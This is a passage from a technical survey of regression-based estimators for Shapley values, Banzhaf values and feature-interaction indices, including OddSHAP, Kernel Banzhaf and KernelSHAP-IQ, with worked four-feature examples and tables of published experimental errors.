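OddSHAP, the estimator that Fumagalli and colleagues built on their analysis of pairing, leaves out the even terms and selects among the odd ones. It represents each feature by yi, which is 1 if the feature is present and −1 if it is absent. Replacing a coalition with its complement reverses the sign of every yi, which changes the sign of a product only if it has an odd number of factors. Every game is a weighted sum of such products (its Fourier terms), so its odd part consists of the terms with an odd number of features.

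The odd part of the four-feature game is

3.5·y1 + 4·y2 + 1.5·y3 + 1.5·y4 + 1.5·y2·y3·y4

Each feature's Shapley value is twice the sum of its own coefficient and an equal share of the coefficient of each product that contains it. Feature 2, for example, gets 2·(4 + 1.5/3) = 9. A regression with these five terms returns the exact Shapley values from eight coalitions, the four single features and their complements. KernelSHAP gave 5.5, 9.5, 4.5 and 4.5 from the same coalitions.

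With many features there are far too many odd products to fit them all, so OddSHAP uses decision trees to choose:

1. Draw m coalitions in complementary pairs and evaluate them.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees, an ensemble in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, to the coalition values.
3. Extract the odd products with the largest coefficients from the trees, keeping about m/10 terms in total, including the d single features.
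4. Fit these terms to half the difference between each coalition's value and its complement's, using the Shapley kernel, and convert the result to Shapley values.

The trees only select the products. The regression then estimates the coefficients from scratch, so errors in the trees do not stop the estimates from converging to the Shapley values. If the budget m is below 10d, it is too small for this regression, and OddSHAP returns the Shapley values of the trees instead.

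Fumagalli and colleagues compared estimators on eight games, with 30 predictions for each and about 100 coalitions per feature in most cases. The table gives mean squared errors relative to Leverage SHAP, so values below 1 are improvements. The last column covers regression-adjusted sampling, which fits trees and then corrects their errors.

| Game | d | PolySHAP, order three | OddSHAP | Regression-adjusted sampling |
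|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (text) | 14 | 1.04 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Estate | 15 | 0.0009 | 0.0015 | 0.04 |
| ViT16 (images) | 16 | 1.09 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Cancer | 30 | 1.25 | 0.13 | 9.4 |
| IL60 | 60 | – | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| CG60 | 60 | – | 0.25 | 3.0 |
| NHANES | 79 | – | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Crime | 101 | – | 0.17 | 0.75 |

OddSHAP had a lower error than Leverage SHAP on every game and the best average rank among the eleven methods tested. PolySHAP's result on Cancer may be due to the budget of 2,281 coalitions, which is only half the number of terms in a full third-order polynomial.

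With 10,000 coalitions, OddSHAP's error was 6 to 62 times lower than Leverage SHAP's, excluding Estate, where the improvement was exceptionally large. But for DistilBERT, this budget covers 61 percent of all coalitions, and few users could evaluate that share for a larger model. Adding too many product terms also made the estimates worse, because the regression began to overfit the sample.

### Correcting the fit by sampling

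PolySHAP and OddSHAP converge to the Shapley values because they use a suitable regression. A decision tree fitted to coalition values has no such guarantee, and its own Shapley values can remain wrong however many coalitions one evaluates. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, solve this by estimating what the fit misses. By linearity, the Shapley values of v are those of the fitted function f plus those of the residual game v − f. One computes the first part exactly and estimates the second from sampled coalitions:

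φ̂i = φi(f) + average over the draws of ai(S)·[v(S) − f(S)]/p(S)

Here ai(S) is the multiplier of v(S) in the Shapley formula for φi, and p(S) is the probability of drawing S. When f fits better, the residuals are smaller and the correction adds less noise.

In the four-feature game, suppose f = 4·z1 + 2·z2 + 6·z1·z2, which lacks the three-way term. Its Shapley values are 7, 5, 0 and 0. The residual is 12 for {2,3,4} and for the full coalition, and zero elsewhere. The full coalition's value is always known, and its residual adds 12/4 = 3 to every feature's estimate, which gives 10, 8, 3 and 3. Suppose we then draw a size from 1 to 3 uniformly and a coalition of that size at random. The probability of drawing {2,3,4} is 1/12, and when it is drawn, the correction subtracts 36 from feature 1's estimate and adds 12 to each of the others. On average, the correction subtracts 3 from feature 1's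 estimate and adds 1 to each of the others, so the estimates average 7, 9, 4 and 4.

The four estimates have a total variance of 132 for a single draw, compared with 594 when f is zero. If f also includes the three-way term, every residual is zero, and so is the variance.

The correction is unbiased only if f does not depend on the coalitions used to correct it. A tree usually fits the coalitions it was trained on more closely than others, so its residuals on them are too small and the correction falls short. Witter and colleagues therefore use cross-fitting. They divide the sample into ten parts, fit a function to nine of them and use the tenth for the correction, then repeat this for each part and average the ten results.

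If f is additive and one skips cross-fitting, the method reduces to Leverage SHAP, because the Leverage SHAP regression has already balanced the residuals so that the correction is exactly zero. With cross-fitting, the additive version becomes unbiased, and in the experiments its average squared error was only 17 percent higher than Leverage SHAP's. Making KernelSHAP unbiased increased its variance far more.

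### Results against KernelSHAP

Witter and colleagues tested an additive version, Linear MSR, and a tree-based version, Tree MSR, with 40 coalitions per feature. (MSR stands for "maximum sample reuse", because every coalition contributes to every feature's estimate.) The table gives the mean squared error relative to the squared length of the true attribution vector, in millionths:

| Dataset | Model explained | Permutation sampling | KernelSHAP | Leverage SHAP | Linear MSR | Tree MSR |
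|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | neural network | 4,260 | 1,570 | 543 | 829 | 17.4 |
| Forest Fires | neural network | 233 | 69.5 | 78.7 | 55.4 | 29.4 |
| Real Estate | neural network | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Bike Sharing | neural network | 5,870 | 2,810 | 1,910 | 2,200 | 620 |
| Breast Cancer | random forest | 1,070 | 2,300 | 973 | 1,030 | 314 |
| Independent | random forest | 274 | 150 | 78.9 | 95.4 | 70.6 |
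| NHANES | random forest | 26.7 | 13.1 | 9.29 | 8.37 | 0.033 |
| Communities | random forest | 103 | 91.5 | 64.5 | 59.2 | 25.8 |
| Mean | | 1,480 | 876 | 457 | 535 | 135 |

Averaged over the datasets, Tree MSR's error was 11 times lower than permutation sampling's, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. Three datasets with large errors dominate these averages. On individual datasets, Tree MSR's error ranged from about 1.5 times higher than Leverage SHAP's on Real Estate to 280 times lower on NHANES, and the median was about three times lower. These are squared errors, so a threefold reduction lowers the typical error by about 40 percent.

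The advantage grows with the budget because the trees' fit keeps improving. With few coalitions the fit is poor, and Tree MSR can do worse than KernelSHAP. *First-Order Efficiency* also warns that very flexible functions can be unstable at small budgets. Its method, EASE, fits a first function to a pilot sample and uses it to set the sampling probabilities. It then draws new coalitions and, with cross-fitting, chooses the function for the final estimate to minimize the estimated leading error.

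In the comparison by Fumagalli and colleagues, boosted trees without the correction had errors 1.4 to 12 times as large as boosted trees with it.

### Running time and the choice of test models

Richer fits are worthwhile mainly when each model evaluation is slow. For Shapley values, cross-fitting made Tree MSR take five to eight times as long as fitting the trees once, but it cut the squared error by about half. OddSHAP uses more terms as the budget grows, so its regression time grows with the cube of the budget. Fumagalli and colleagues recommend capping the number of products at large budgets. In a test with a simulated delay of one millisecond per coalition, the ranking by total running time was still similar to the ranking by number of coalitions.

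Measuring errors requires exact Shapley values, and for models with 30 or more features these studies obtained them only from tree ensembles. Such models account for ten of the 15 games in *PolySHAP*, six of the eight in the OddSHAP study and four of the eight datasets in the table above. This could favour estimators that fit trees, as *PolySHAP* acknowledges for regression-adjusted sampling.

The choice of models may also favour low-order polynomials. Fumagalli and colleagues included a method that assumes no interactions among five or more features. Its error was about a seventh of OddSHAP's on the Cancer trees, but 35 times OddSHAP's on DistilBERT. They confirmed that such interactions are largely negligible in the tree models but not in the neural networks. In their tests at about 100 coalitions per feature, OddSHAP's squared error was lower than Leverage SHAP's by a factor of 4 to 670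 on tree models, but only by factors of 1.7 and 2.7 on the two neural networks. Third-order PolySHAP gave no improvement on either network.

Tree-based fits can also work well when the model being explained is not a tree model. Tree MSR beat Leverage SHAP on three of the four neural networks in its own study, and regression-adjusted sampling had the lowest error on both networks in the OddSHAP study. Tree-based fits can also do poorly on tree models. For the breast cancer data, Tree MSR was three times as accurate as Leverage SHAP in one study, while regression-adjusted sampling was nine times less accurate in the other, which used a different tree ensemble, fitting program and budget. One possible reason is that a linear regression easily fits an almost additive game with many features, whereas a tree ensemble needs many splits to approximate it.

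## Regression estimates of Banzhaf values and other semivalues

The regressions so far all estimate Shapley values. With different weights on the coalitions, least squares estimates a different value. Equal weights give the Banzhaf value, named after John Banzhaf, who used it in the 1960s to analyse weighted voting. It averages a feature's marginal contributions over all coalitions of the other features and counts each coalition equally:

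ψi = (1/2^(d−1)) · Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

This amounts to tossing a fair coin for each of the other features and recording what feature i then adds. In the four-feature game v = 4·z1 + 2·z2 + 6·z1·z2 + 12·z2·z3·z4, feature 3 adds 12 in two of the eight coalitions of the other features and nothing in the rest, so ψ3 = 24/8 = 3. In general, each member of a term receives the coefficient times the chance that all the other members are present:

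- ψ1 = 4 + 6/2 = 7
- ψ2 = 2 + 6/2 + 12/4 = 8
- ψ3 = ψ4 = 12/4 = 3

These values sum to 21, although the output rises by 24. They include all of the two-way term of 6 but only three quarters of the three-way term of 12. The Banzhaf value therefore violates the efficiency axiom when three or more features interact. If the three-way term were negative, the sum would be too large. In a game with only two-way interactions, Banzhaf and Shapley values are identical.

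Shapley and Banzhaf values are both semivalues, which average a feature's marginal contributions with a weight p(s) that depends only on the size s of the coalition the feature joins. The weights of all the coalitions a feature can join must sum to 1. Semivalues satisfy all the Shapley axioms except efficiency, and the Shapley value is the only semivalue that also satisfies efficiency (Wang and Jia, 2022, *Data Banzhaf*). Another semivalue is the leave-one-out value, v(all) − v(all except i), which puts all the weight on the coalition of all the other features.

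### Least squares with equal weights

To obtain Banzhaf values by regression, one fits an additive function to all 2^d coalitions, including the empty and the full one, with equal weights and no constraints. It helps to replace each zi by zi − 1/2, which is 1/2 for a present feature and −1/2 for an absent one. Two features have the same sign in half of the coalitions and opposite signs in the other half, so their products cancel. Each coefficient then has its own separate solution:

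βi = (1/2^(d−2)) · Σ (zi − 1/2)·v(S)

This is the average value of the coalitions with feature i minus the average value of those without it. For feature 1, the averages are 9.5 and 2.5, so the difference is 7. Pairing each coalition that contains i with the same coalition without i turns the difference into an average of marginal contributions, which is the Banzhaf value.

The fitted function equals −4.5 for the empty coalition and 16.5 for the full coalition, while the game's values are 0 and 24. KernelSHAP gives these two coalitions infinite weight, which forces the fit to match the game on both. Imposing the efficiency constraint on the equal-weight regression would raise every coefficient by 0.75, to 7.75, 8.75, 3.75 and 3.75, which are neither Banzhaf nor Shapley values.

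Equal weights also place most of the total weight on medium-sized coalitions. With 100 features, about 96 percent of all coalitions contain between 40 and 60 of them. A Banzhaf value therefore mostly measures what a feature adds when roughly half of the others are missing, and depends very little on what it adds when it is the first or last to join.

Hammer and Holzman related Banzhaf values to least squares in 1992. *Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) describes that result as limited to games whose values are 0 or 1 and never fall when a feature joins a coalition. The calculation above needs neither restriction.

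### Kernel Banzhaf

Liu and colleagues turned the regression into an estimator. The regression matrix has one row per coalition, with entries of 1/2 and −1/2, and no intercept column. Every row has the same squared length, d/4, and the columns are perpendicular to one another, so every row has the same leverage score, d/2^d, which measures its influence on the fit. Leverage sampling is therefore the same as uniform sampling, and a coalition can be drawn by tossing a fair coin for each feature to decide whether to include it.

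Kernel Banzhaf draws m/2 coalitions in this way, adds their complements and solves ordinary least squares on the m rows. Sampling without replacement made no visible difference until the budget covered all coalitions.

Kernel Banzhaf estimates 4, 8, 3 and 3 for the four-feature game from the four single features and their complements. KernelSHAP gave 5.5, 9.5, 4.5 and 4.5 from the same eight coalitions, which is 1.5 more for each feature. The difference comes from KernelSHAP's efficiency constraint. Kernel Banzhaf's estimates sum to 18, and there is no known total to correct them against.

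Pairing works for the same reason as before, because Banzhaf values also depend only on the differences between coalitions and their complements. It matters even more here because the regression has no intercept. Without pairs, the average coalition value counts as part of the misfit and adds noise. The table gives the large-sample variance in the four-feature game, summed over the features and scaled to one coalition evaluation:

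| Estimator | Total variance |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, each feature separately | 792 |
| Maximum sample reuse (MSR) | 573 |
| Kernel Banzhaf without pairs | 756 |
| Kernel Banzhaf | 72 |

The Monte Carlo estimator averages sampled marginal contributions. Wang and Jia's MSR estimator takes the average value of the sampled coalitions with a feature and subtracts the average value of those without it. Adding an intercept to the unpaired regression would lower its variance from 756 to 180.

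### The guarantee and the experiments

Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared error of Kernel Banzhaf is at most ε·γ·‖ψ‖² if m is on the order of d·log(d/δ) + d/(ε·δ), the same order as for Leverage SHAP. The factor γ is again the ratio of what the best additive function leaves unexplained to what it explains. The comparable bound for MSR depends on the largest coalition value instead of the size of the Banzhaf values.

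Liu and colleagues call γ typically small but report a median of about 100 on the datasets where they could compute it. With that value, guaranteeing a relative squared error of 0.001 would require an ε of 0.00001 and a very large sample, yet their experiments reached such errors with 20 coalitions per feature. One likely reason for the gap is that γ includes the average coalition value, which pairing removes. In the four-feature game, γ is 1.44, but it would be 0.07 if it counted only the part of the misfit that pairing does not remove.

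The experiments used tree ensembles on eight datasets with 8 to 241 features, for which a tree algorithm supplies exact Banzhaf values. With 20d evaluations and 50 runs, the median squared error relative to ‖ψ‖² was:

- at most 0.0012 for Kernel Banzhaf
- 0.0019 to 0.0173 for Monte Carlo
- 0.037 to 0.055 for MSR

Monte Carlo's squared error was roughly 13 to 29 times that of Kernel Banzhaf, excluding NHANES, where Kernel Banzhaf's error rounds to zero. The version without pairs had the second-lowest error, unlike in the four-feature game. Results were similar for neural networks on four small datasets.

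In a purely additive game, MSR has an expected relative error of (d − 1)/m, or just under 0.05 at this budget, because the coalitions it compares with and without feature i also differ in their other features. MSR's measured errors are close to this value, which suggests that the tree ensembles were nearly additive. A regression fits the additive part exactly, so these tests favour it, and the regression's advantage could be smaller for models with strong interactions.

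Monte Carlo did best in one comparison, the ranking of all features. Many features had Banzhaf values near zero, and when a feature has no effect, every marginal contribution that Monte Carlo samples for it is exactly zero. Kernel Banzhaf did best at ranking the most important fifth of the features, especially on the larger datasets.

*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* later placed MSR and regression in one framework. MSR's separate averages also implicitly fit a function, but it is cruder because it distinguishes only between coalitions with and without the feature in question. Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo, which uses sampling to correct a fitted function's errors, also extends to Banzhaf values.

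### Weights for other semivalues

Li and Yu (2024), in *Faster Approximation of Probabilistic and Distributional Values via Least Squares*, give a general rule for choosing the regression weights. A coalition of size s, other than the empty and the full one, gets the weight

w(s) = p(s − 1) + p(s)

The two parts reflect the two ways a coalition's value enters a marginal contribution, as the value after one of its members joins or the value before another feature joins. The Shapley weights give a multiple of the Shapley kernel, and the Banzhaf weights give a constant. The table applies the rule to the four-feature game. It includes two Beta Shapley values, for which a probability t is drawn from a beta distribution and each other feature is then included with probability t. Beta(1, 1) gives the Shapley value, and Beta(4, 1) favours small coalitions.

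| Semivalue | Weights for sizes 1, 2, 3 | Features 1 to 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 2 : 1 : 2 | 7, 9, 4, 4 | 24 |
| Beta(2, 2) | 3 : 2 : 3 | 7, 8.6, 3.6, 3.6 | 22.8 |
| Banzhaf | 1 : 1 : 1 | 7, 8, 3, 3 | 21 |
| Beta(4, 1) | 10 : 2 : 1 | 5.2, 4, 0.8, 0.8 | 10.8 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 : 0 : 1 | 10, 20, 12, 12 | 54 |

These regressions get the differences between features right, but they can shift all the coefficients by the same amount. If only the ranking matters, no correction is necessary. For the Shapley value, the known total T determines the shift. Other semivalues have no known total, so Li and Yu add an artificial feature that never changes the output. Its true value is zero, so the value calculated for it is the shift.

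The Banzhaf values in the four-feature game can be computed from the 30 coalitions of five features, four real and one artificial, that are neither empty nor full. Each feature's score is 1/8 of the total value of the coalitions that contain it. The scores are 16, 17, 12 and 12 for the real features and 9 for the artificial one. Subtracting 9 from the real features' scores gives their Banzhaf values, 7, 8, 3 and 3.

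Li and Yu's estimator, GELS, replaces these sums with averages over sampled coalitions. If coalition values are bounded, GELS needs on the order of (d/ε²)·log(d/δ) evaluations to estimate the whole vector of Banzhaf values, or of Beta Shapley values with both parameters above 1, to within a distance ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound for sampling marginal contributions separately has d² in place of d. For the Shapley value, the bound for a version that uses the known total has an extra factor of log²(d). With paired sampling, this version is the same as unbiased KernelSHAP, so the bound also applies to that estimator.

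GELS is derived from a regression but does not solve one on the sample, so, like unbiased KernelSHAP, it does not fit the additive part of the game exactly. In Li and Yu's tests, which valued 24 training examples, it was among the fastest methods that work for every semivalue. But its relative error for Banzhaf values fell more slowly than MSR's, and KernelSHAP could converge faster than the Shapley version of GELS.

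Liu and colleagues also extend their regression to other semivalues by making the matrix entries depend on coalition size and then correcting the solution. Their error bound for this extension contains the factor (1 + d·b)³, where b is zero for Banzhaf values and grows with the differences between the weights for neighbouring coalition sizes. For Shapley values, this factor is about 5.8 with four features and about 900,000 with 100. Initial experiments suggested that accuracy can also suffer, so the Shapley kernel remains the better choice for Shapley values.

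### Data valuation and the question of noise

Banzhaf values are used to explain predictions, but much of the recent interest in them comes from data valuation, where the players are training examples and v(S) is usually the accuracy of a model trained on the examples in S. Each evaluation of v requires training a model, so it is important to keep the number of sampled subsets small. The lack of an efficiency constraint matters less than in explanation, because analysts often need only a ranking of the examples, for instance to remove the worst ones. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) is a recent application.

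Training is often random, so the same examples can produce models with different accuracies. Wang and Jia valued 20 images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, five of them mislabelled, in five runs that differed only in the training seed. The rankings were almost uncorrelated between runs, with an average rank correlation of about 0.04 for Shapley values and 0.001 for leave-one-out values.

Wang and Jia define a safety margin to compare semivalues. Suppose two examples differ by at least τ, on average, at every coalition size. The safety margin is the smallest change to the game that can reverse their order, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes over all 2^d coalitions. Wang and Jia prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest margin of all semivalues. With 20 examples, their definition gives margins of 362τ for the Banzhaf value, 9.2τ for the Shapley value and 0.7τ for leave-one-out.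 The Shapley value has a smaller margin than the Banzhaf value because it puts a large weight on a few very small and very large coalitions.

This result concerns values computed from all 2^d noisy evaluations. A sample contains far fewer, so less of the noise averages out. If every evaluation has fresh, independent noise with standard deviation σ, then with 1,000 evaluations and 20 examples, the noise in the estimated difference between two examples has a standard deviation of about 0.09σ for Kernel Banzhaf and 0.12σ for KernelSHAP. The Banzhaf value keeps a modest advantage, which grows only slowly with the number of examples.

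The condition on τ is also strict. Two examples may differ mainly in small training sets, which the Banzhaf value gives little weight, and a stable ranking is of little use if it averages away the difference of interest. Wang and Jia report that Banzhaf values outperformed Shapley and Beta Shapley values at detecting bad data and at weighting training examples when training was random. These results are more direct evidence of the Banzhaf value's usefulness than the margin is.

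Liu and colleagues added independent noise to the coalition values and measured how accurately different estimators recovered the same Banzhaf values. Kernel Banzhaf was the most accurate at low noise levels, MSR caught up at high ones, and Monte Carlo was the worst throughout. This pattern follows from the estimators' variances. Noise adds 4σ²/m to the variance of each estimate from Kernel Banzhaf or MSR, and d times as much for Monte Carlo, where each evaluation is used for only one feature. Kernel Banzhaf also fits the additive part exactly, but this no longer helps once noise dominates. The experiment supports using Kernel Banzhaf to estimate Banzhaf values, but it cannot show that Banzhaf values are more robust than Shapley values because it did not include Shapley values.

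The case for robustness is even weaker when explaining a fixed model, because the main noise in the coalition values usually comes from sampling background rows. Evaluating more coalitions does not reduce this error for either the Banzhaf or the Shapley value.

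## Regression estimates of interactions between features

Shapley values, Banzhaf values and other semivalues give each feature one number, so they cannot show which features work together. For example, the four-feature game v = 4·z1 + 2·z2 + 6·z1·z2 + 12·z2·z3·z4 has the same Shapley values (7, 9, 4 and 4) as an additive game. An interaction index also assigns numbers to groups of features, usually pairs, and these numbers differ between the two games.

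*KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a model of Californian house prices. For one property in San Francisco, latitude and longitude both have positive Shapley values. When pairs of features are also given credit, latitude contributes almost nothing alone, and most of its credit moves to the pair of latitude and longitude, which together locate the house.

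### The Shapley interaction index

For a coalition S that contains neither i nor j, the interaction of the two features is

Δij(S) = v(S ∪ {i,j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

This is how much more feature i adds when j is already present. A positive number means that the features reinforce each other, and a negative one that they overlap. Because the number varies with S, an index has to average it. The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens defined in 1999, uses

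I(ij) = Σ [ s!·(d − s − 2)! / (d − 1)! ] · Δij(S)

As in the Shapley value, each size of S, here from 0 to d − 2, has the same total weight.

With four features, the index for a pair gives the empty coalition weight 1/3, each of the other two features alone 1/6, and both together 1/3. Features 2 and 3 interact only when feature 4 is present, so Δ is 12 for {4} and {1,4} and zero otherwise, and their index is 12/6 + 12/3 = 6. In general, a term with r features contributes its coefficient divided by r − 1 to every pair inside it. The index is therefore 6 for {1,2}, {2,3}, {2,4} and {3,4}, and 0 for {1,3} and {1,4}.

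The index satisfies linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom. Under a fourth axiom, the interaction of i and j equals the Shapley value of the two merged into one player, minus the Shapley values of i in the game without j and of j in the game without i. For features 2 and 3, the interaction is 11 − 5 − 0 = 6.

However, the index does not divide up the prediction, because the Shapley values already sum to 24 and the pairs add another 24. A correction called k-SII, where k is the largest group size considered, removes the double counting. For k = 2, it subtracts half of each interaction from the Shapley value of each of its two features. The values for single features become 4, 0, −2 and −2, the pairs keep their values, and the total is 24.

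The corrected numbers also predict coalition values better than Shapley values alone. In Lundberg and Lee's sickness-score example, the Shapley values predict a score of 1 for fever alone, but the actual score is 5. The interaction of fever and cough is 2 − 5 − 5 + 0 = −8. 2-SII therefore assigns 5 to each symptom and −8 to the pair, which reproduces every score.

### Adding pairs to the KernelSHAP regression

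An obvious way to estimate interactions is to add the products zi·zj to the KernelSHAP regression and read off their coefficients. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, worked out what this produces. Their regression minimizes

Σ μ(s)·[ v(S) − Σ bQ ]²

where μ is the Shapley kernel and the inner sum runs over all groups Q inside S with at most k features, including the empty group. The polynomial must equal v on the empty and the full coalition. The solution is the Faith-Shap index, and for k = 1 it consists of the Shapley values.

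For k = 2, the four-feature game has Faith-Shap values of 6 for the pairs {1,2}, {2,3}, {2,4} and {3,4}, 0 for the other two pairs, and 4, 0, −2 and −2 for the single features. 2-SII gives the same values, as it does for every game whose terms have at most three features.

Larger terms separate them. In the game 60·z1·z2·z3·z4, the results are:

| Index | Each pair | Each single feature | Total | Kernel-weighted squared error |
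|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 18 | −12 | 60 | 495 |
| 2-SII | 20 | −15 | 60 | 525 |

Faith-Shap has the smaller error by construction. Its pair values are also averages of Δij(S), but with different weights. The sets S of size s have a total weight of 6·(s + 1)·(d − 1 − s)/[(d + 1)·d·(d − 1)], which is largest for middle sizes. With 20 features, this weight ranges from 1.4 percent for the smallest and largest sizes to 7.5 percent for the middle one, while the Shapley interaction index gives every size 5.3 percent. The Shapley kernel produces equal weights for all sizes for single features, but not for pairs.

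Tsai and colleagues justify their index by the axioms it satisfies as well as by its fit. They extend linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency to groups of features, and note that for k above 1 these four axioms do not determine a unique index. The Shapley–Taylor index also satisfies them. For k = 2, Shapley–Taylor gives single features only what they are worth alone and splits every larger term equally among its pairs, so {2,3} gets 4 in the four-feature game.

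Tsai and colleagues therefore also require the index to solve a weighted regression of this kind, which makes it linear. Under symmetry, the weights can depend only on coalition size, and efficiency requires infinite weights for the empty and full coalitions. If the index must also satisfy the dummy axiom, the only possible weighting is the Shapley kernel.

The conflict between fit and averaging is specific to the Shapley case. With equal weights and no constraint, the same regression gives the Faith-Banzhaf index. For the largest groups, its values equal the Banzhaf interaction index, which is the plain average of a group's interaction over all coalitions of the other features.

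### Regressions on what is left over

KernelSHAP-IQ obtains the Shapley interaction index from a sequence of regressions. It starts with the additive function u, whose coefficients are the Shapley values, and fits a second function to the residuals v − u:

−½ · Σ I(ij), summed over the pairs that S splits

A coalition S splits a pair of features if it contains exactly one of them. A coalition of size s has weight 1/C(d − 4, s − 2) if s is between 2 and d − 2, and a very large weight otherwise. As this large weight tends to infinity, the fitted coefficients approach the Shapley interaction index.

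In the four-feature game, the second fit looks like this:

| S and its complement | Residuals | Average | Pairs split, with I = 6 | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2,3,4} | −3, −3 | −3 | {1,2} | −3 |
| {2}, {1,3,4} | −7, −11 | −9 | {1,2}, {2,3}, {2,4} | −9 |
| {3}, {1,2,4} | −4, −8 | −6 | {2,3}, {3,4} | −6 |
| {4}, {1,2,3} | −4, −8 | −6 | {2,4}, {3,4} | −6 |
| {1,2}, {3,4} | −4, −8 | −6 | {2,3}, {2,4} | −6 |
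| {1,3}, {2,4} | −7, −11 | −9 | {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,4} | −9 |
| {1,4}, {2,3} | −7, −11 | −9 | {1,2}, {2,4}, {3,4} | −9 |

A coalition and its complement split the same pairs of features, so the fitted value is the same for both and can only match the average of their residuals. For example, no choice of coefficients gives both −7 for {2} and −11 for its complement, {1,3,4}. The very large weights therefore cannot become exact constraints here, although they do in KernelSHAP.

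The table also shows that pair interactions depend only on the even part of the game and Shapley values only on the odd part. If a sample contains every coalition's complement with the same weight, errors in the estimated Shapley values change only the odd part of the residuals, so they do not affect the pair estimates. In other samples, these errors do affect the pair estimates. Fumagalli and colleagues warn that poor estimates at one order can make those at higher orders less accurate.

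The full algorithm evaluates each sampled coalition only once:

1. Draw coalitions with the KernelSHAP probabilities, including the smallest and largest sizes completely if the budget allows, and evaluate them.
2. Fit the additive function to get estimates of the Shapley values.
3. Subtract the fitted function from the coalition values.
4. Fit the pair function to these residuals with the second set of weights.
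5. For triples and larger groups, subtract the latest fit and repeat with the weights for that order.
6. Combine the estimates into k-SII if the results should sum to the prediction.

For groups of three or more features, step 5 changes. The regression uses only the coalitions with k to d − k features, where k is the size of the group. The algorithm multiplies the residuals of the other coalitions by their weights in the definition of the index and adds the result.

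Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the regressions return the right values for single features and, with at least four features, for pairs. They conjecture the same for larger groups of up to d/2 features. An appendix to *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) reports numerical checks for up to 11 features. The conjectured matrix inverse matched the computed one, and the formula recovered the known interactions of ten random games at each setting, with mean squared errors below 10⁻¹⁰. These checks are good evidence for small d, but no one appears to have published a proof since.

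### A shortcut that estimates the other index

Fumagalli and colleagues also tested a simpler version that fits all orders in one regression with the Shapley kernel. They call it inconsistent because its interaction estimates do not converge to the Shapley interaction index. Its single-feature estimates did converge to the Shapley values in their tests.

For pairs, the coefficients of the single regression converge to the Faith-Shap values instead. The indicator for S containing exactly one feature of a pair equals zi + zj − 2·zi·zj, so the regression fits the same quadratic polynomials as Faith-Shap, with the same weights. The result for single features is consistent with the later proof in *PolySHAP* that adding products to the regression leaves the Shapley values unchanged.

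### Experiments with KernelSHAP-IQ

The comparison covered models for tables, text and images with 8 to 16 features, and synthetic games with 20 and 40. Fumagalli and colleagues computed the true interactions of the real models from all 2^d coalitions. The other methods were permutation sampling, SHAP-IQ (which extends unbiased KernelSHAP to interactions) and SVARM-IQ, which groups coalitions by size and by which of the interacting features they contain, and averages within each group.

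The appendix gives the number of coalitions that each method needed to reach a given mean squared error, averaged over ten runs:

| Model and error | KernelSHAP-IQ | Single regression | SVARM-IQ | SHAP-IQ | Permutation sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices (d = 8), 0.002 | 75 | 50 | 130 | 180 | 195 |
| House prices (d = 8), 0.001 | 85 | 70 | 170 | 240 | 600 |
| Film reviews (d = 14), 0.001 | 2,800 | not reached | 2,800 | 5,500 | over 16,384 |
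| Film reviews (d = 14), 0.0005 | 4,000 | not reached | 4,000 | 7,200 | over 16,384 |

On house prices, KernelSHAP-IQ needed about half as many coalitions as SVARM-IQ. On film reviews the two were equal, and for pairs of image patches in a vision transformer, SVARM-IQ was more accurate. The regression's advantage is therefore less general for interactions than for single features.

These are also small problems. The 85 coalitions are a third of the 256 possible for the house-price model, and the 4,000 are a quarter of the 16,384 possible for a 14-word review. Sampling therefore reduces the number of evaluations by a factor of about three or four, far less than the reduction that makes KernelSHAP practical for 100 features.

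The single regression performed well with small budgets, and its failure to converge was not visible in the larger synthetic games. This is unsurprising because those games had no terms with more than four features. For a four-way term, the two indices give each pair 3/10 and 1/3 of the coefficient, and this difference can easily be smaller than the sampling error.

### Which index to estimate

Faith-Shap and the Shapley interaction index are different quantities, and neither approximates the other. Faith-Shap finds the polynomial of a given order that best reproduces the coalition values under the Shapley kernel. The Shapley interaction index measures how strongly two features interact on average, giving equal weight to every size of surrounding coalition.

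Tsai and colleagues illustrate their preference for Faith-Shap with a team of 11 people. Each person contributes 1, each pair loses p through poor cooperation, and someone working alone produces nothing. For p = 0.1, one might expect an interaction of about −0.1 between any two people. Faith-Shap gives −0.091, the Shapley interaction index gives 0 and Shapley–Taylor gives +0.1. But the example suits Faith-Shap, because the payoff is a quadratic polynomial except when someone works alone. The Shapley interaction index gives that exception more weight, and whether this is a fault depends on how much very small coalitions matter to the user.

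Faith-Shap values also change with the highest order k. In the four-feature game, the pair {2,3} gets 6 for k = 2 but 0 for k = 3, because Faith-Shap then assigns the whole 12 to the triple {2,3,4}. The Shapley interaction index of {2,3} is 6 in both cases, which makes the index easier to compare across analyses. However, its values need the k-SII correction to sum to the prediction, and the corrected values of smaller groups also change with k.

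Faith-Shap is the more direct choice for predicting how the output changes when features are removed. The Shapley interaction index is better for measuring one pair's interaction independently of which other groups are in the analysis. The shapiq library offers both, as "RegressionFSII" and "KernelSHAPIQ", so a report of "Shapley interactions" should name the index and its highest order.

### The number of coefficients

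Both regressions need a coefficient for every group they cover:

| Largest group | d = 20 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Single features | 20 | 100 |
| Pairs | 210 | 5,050 |
| Triples | 1,350 | 166,750 |
| Groups of four | 6,195 | 4,087,975 |

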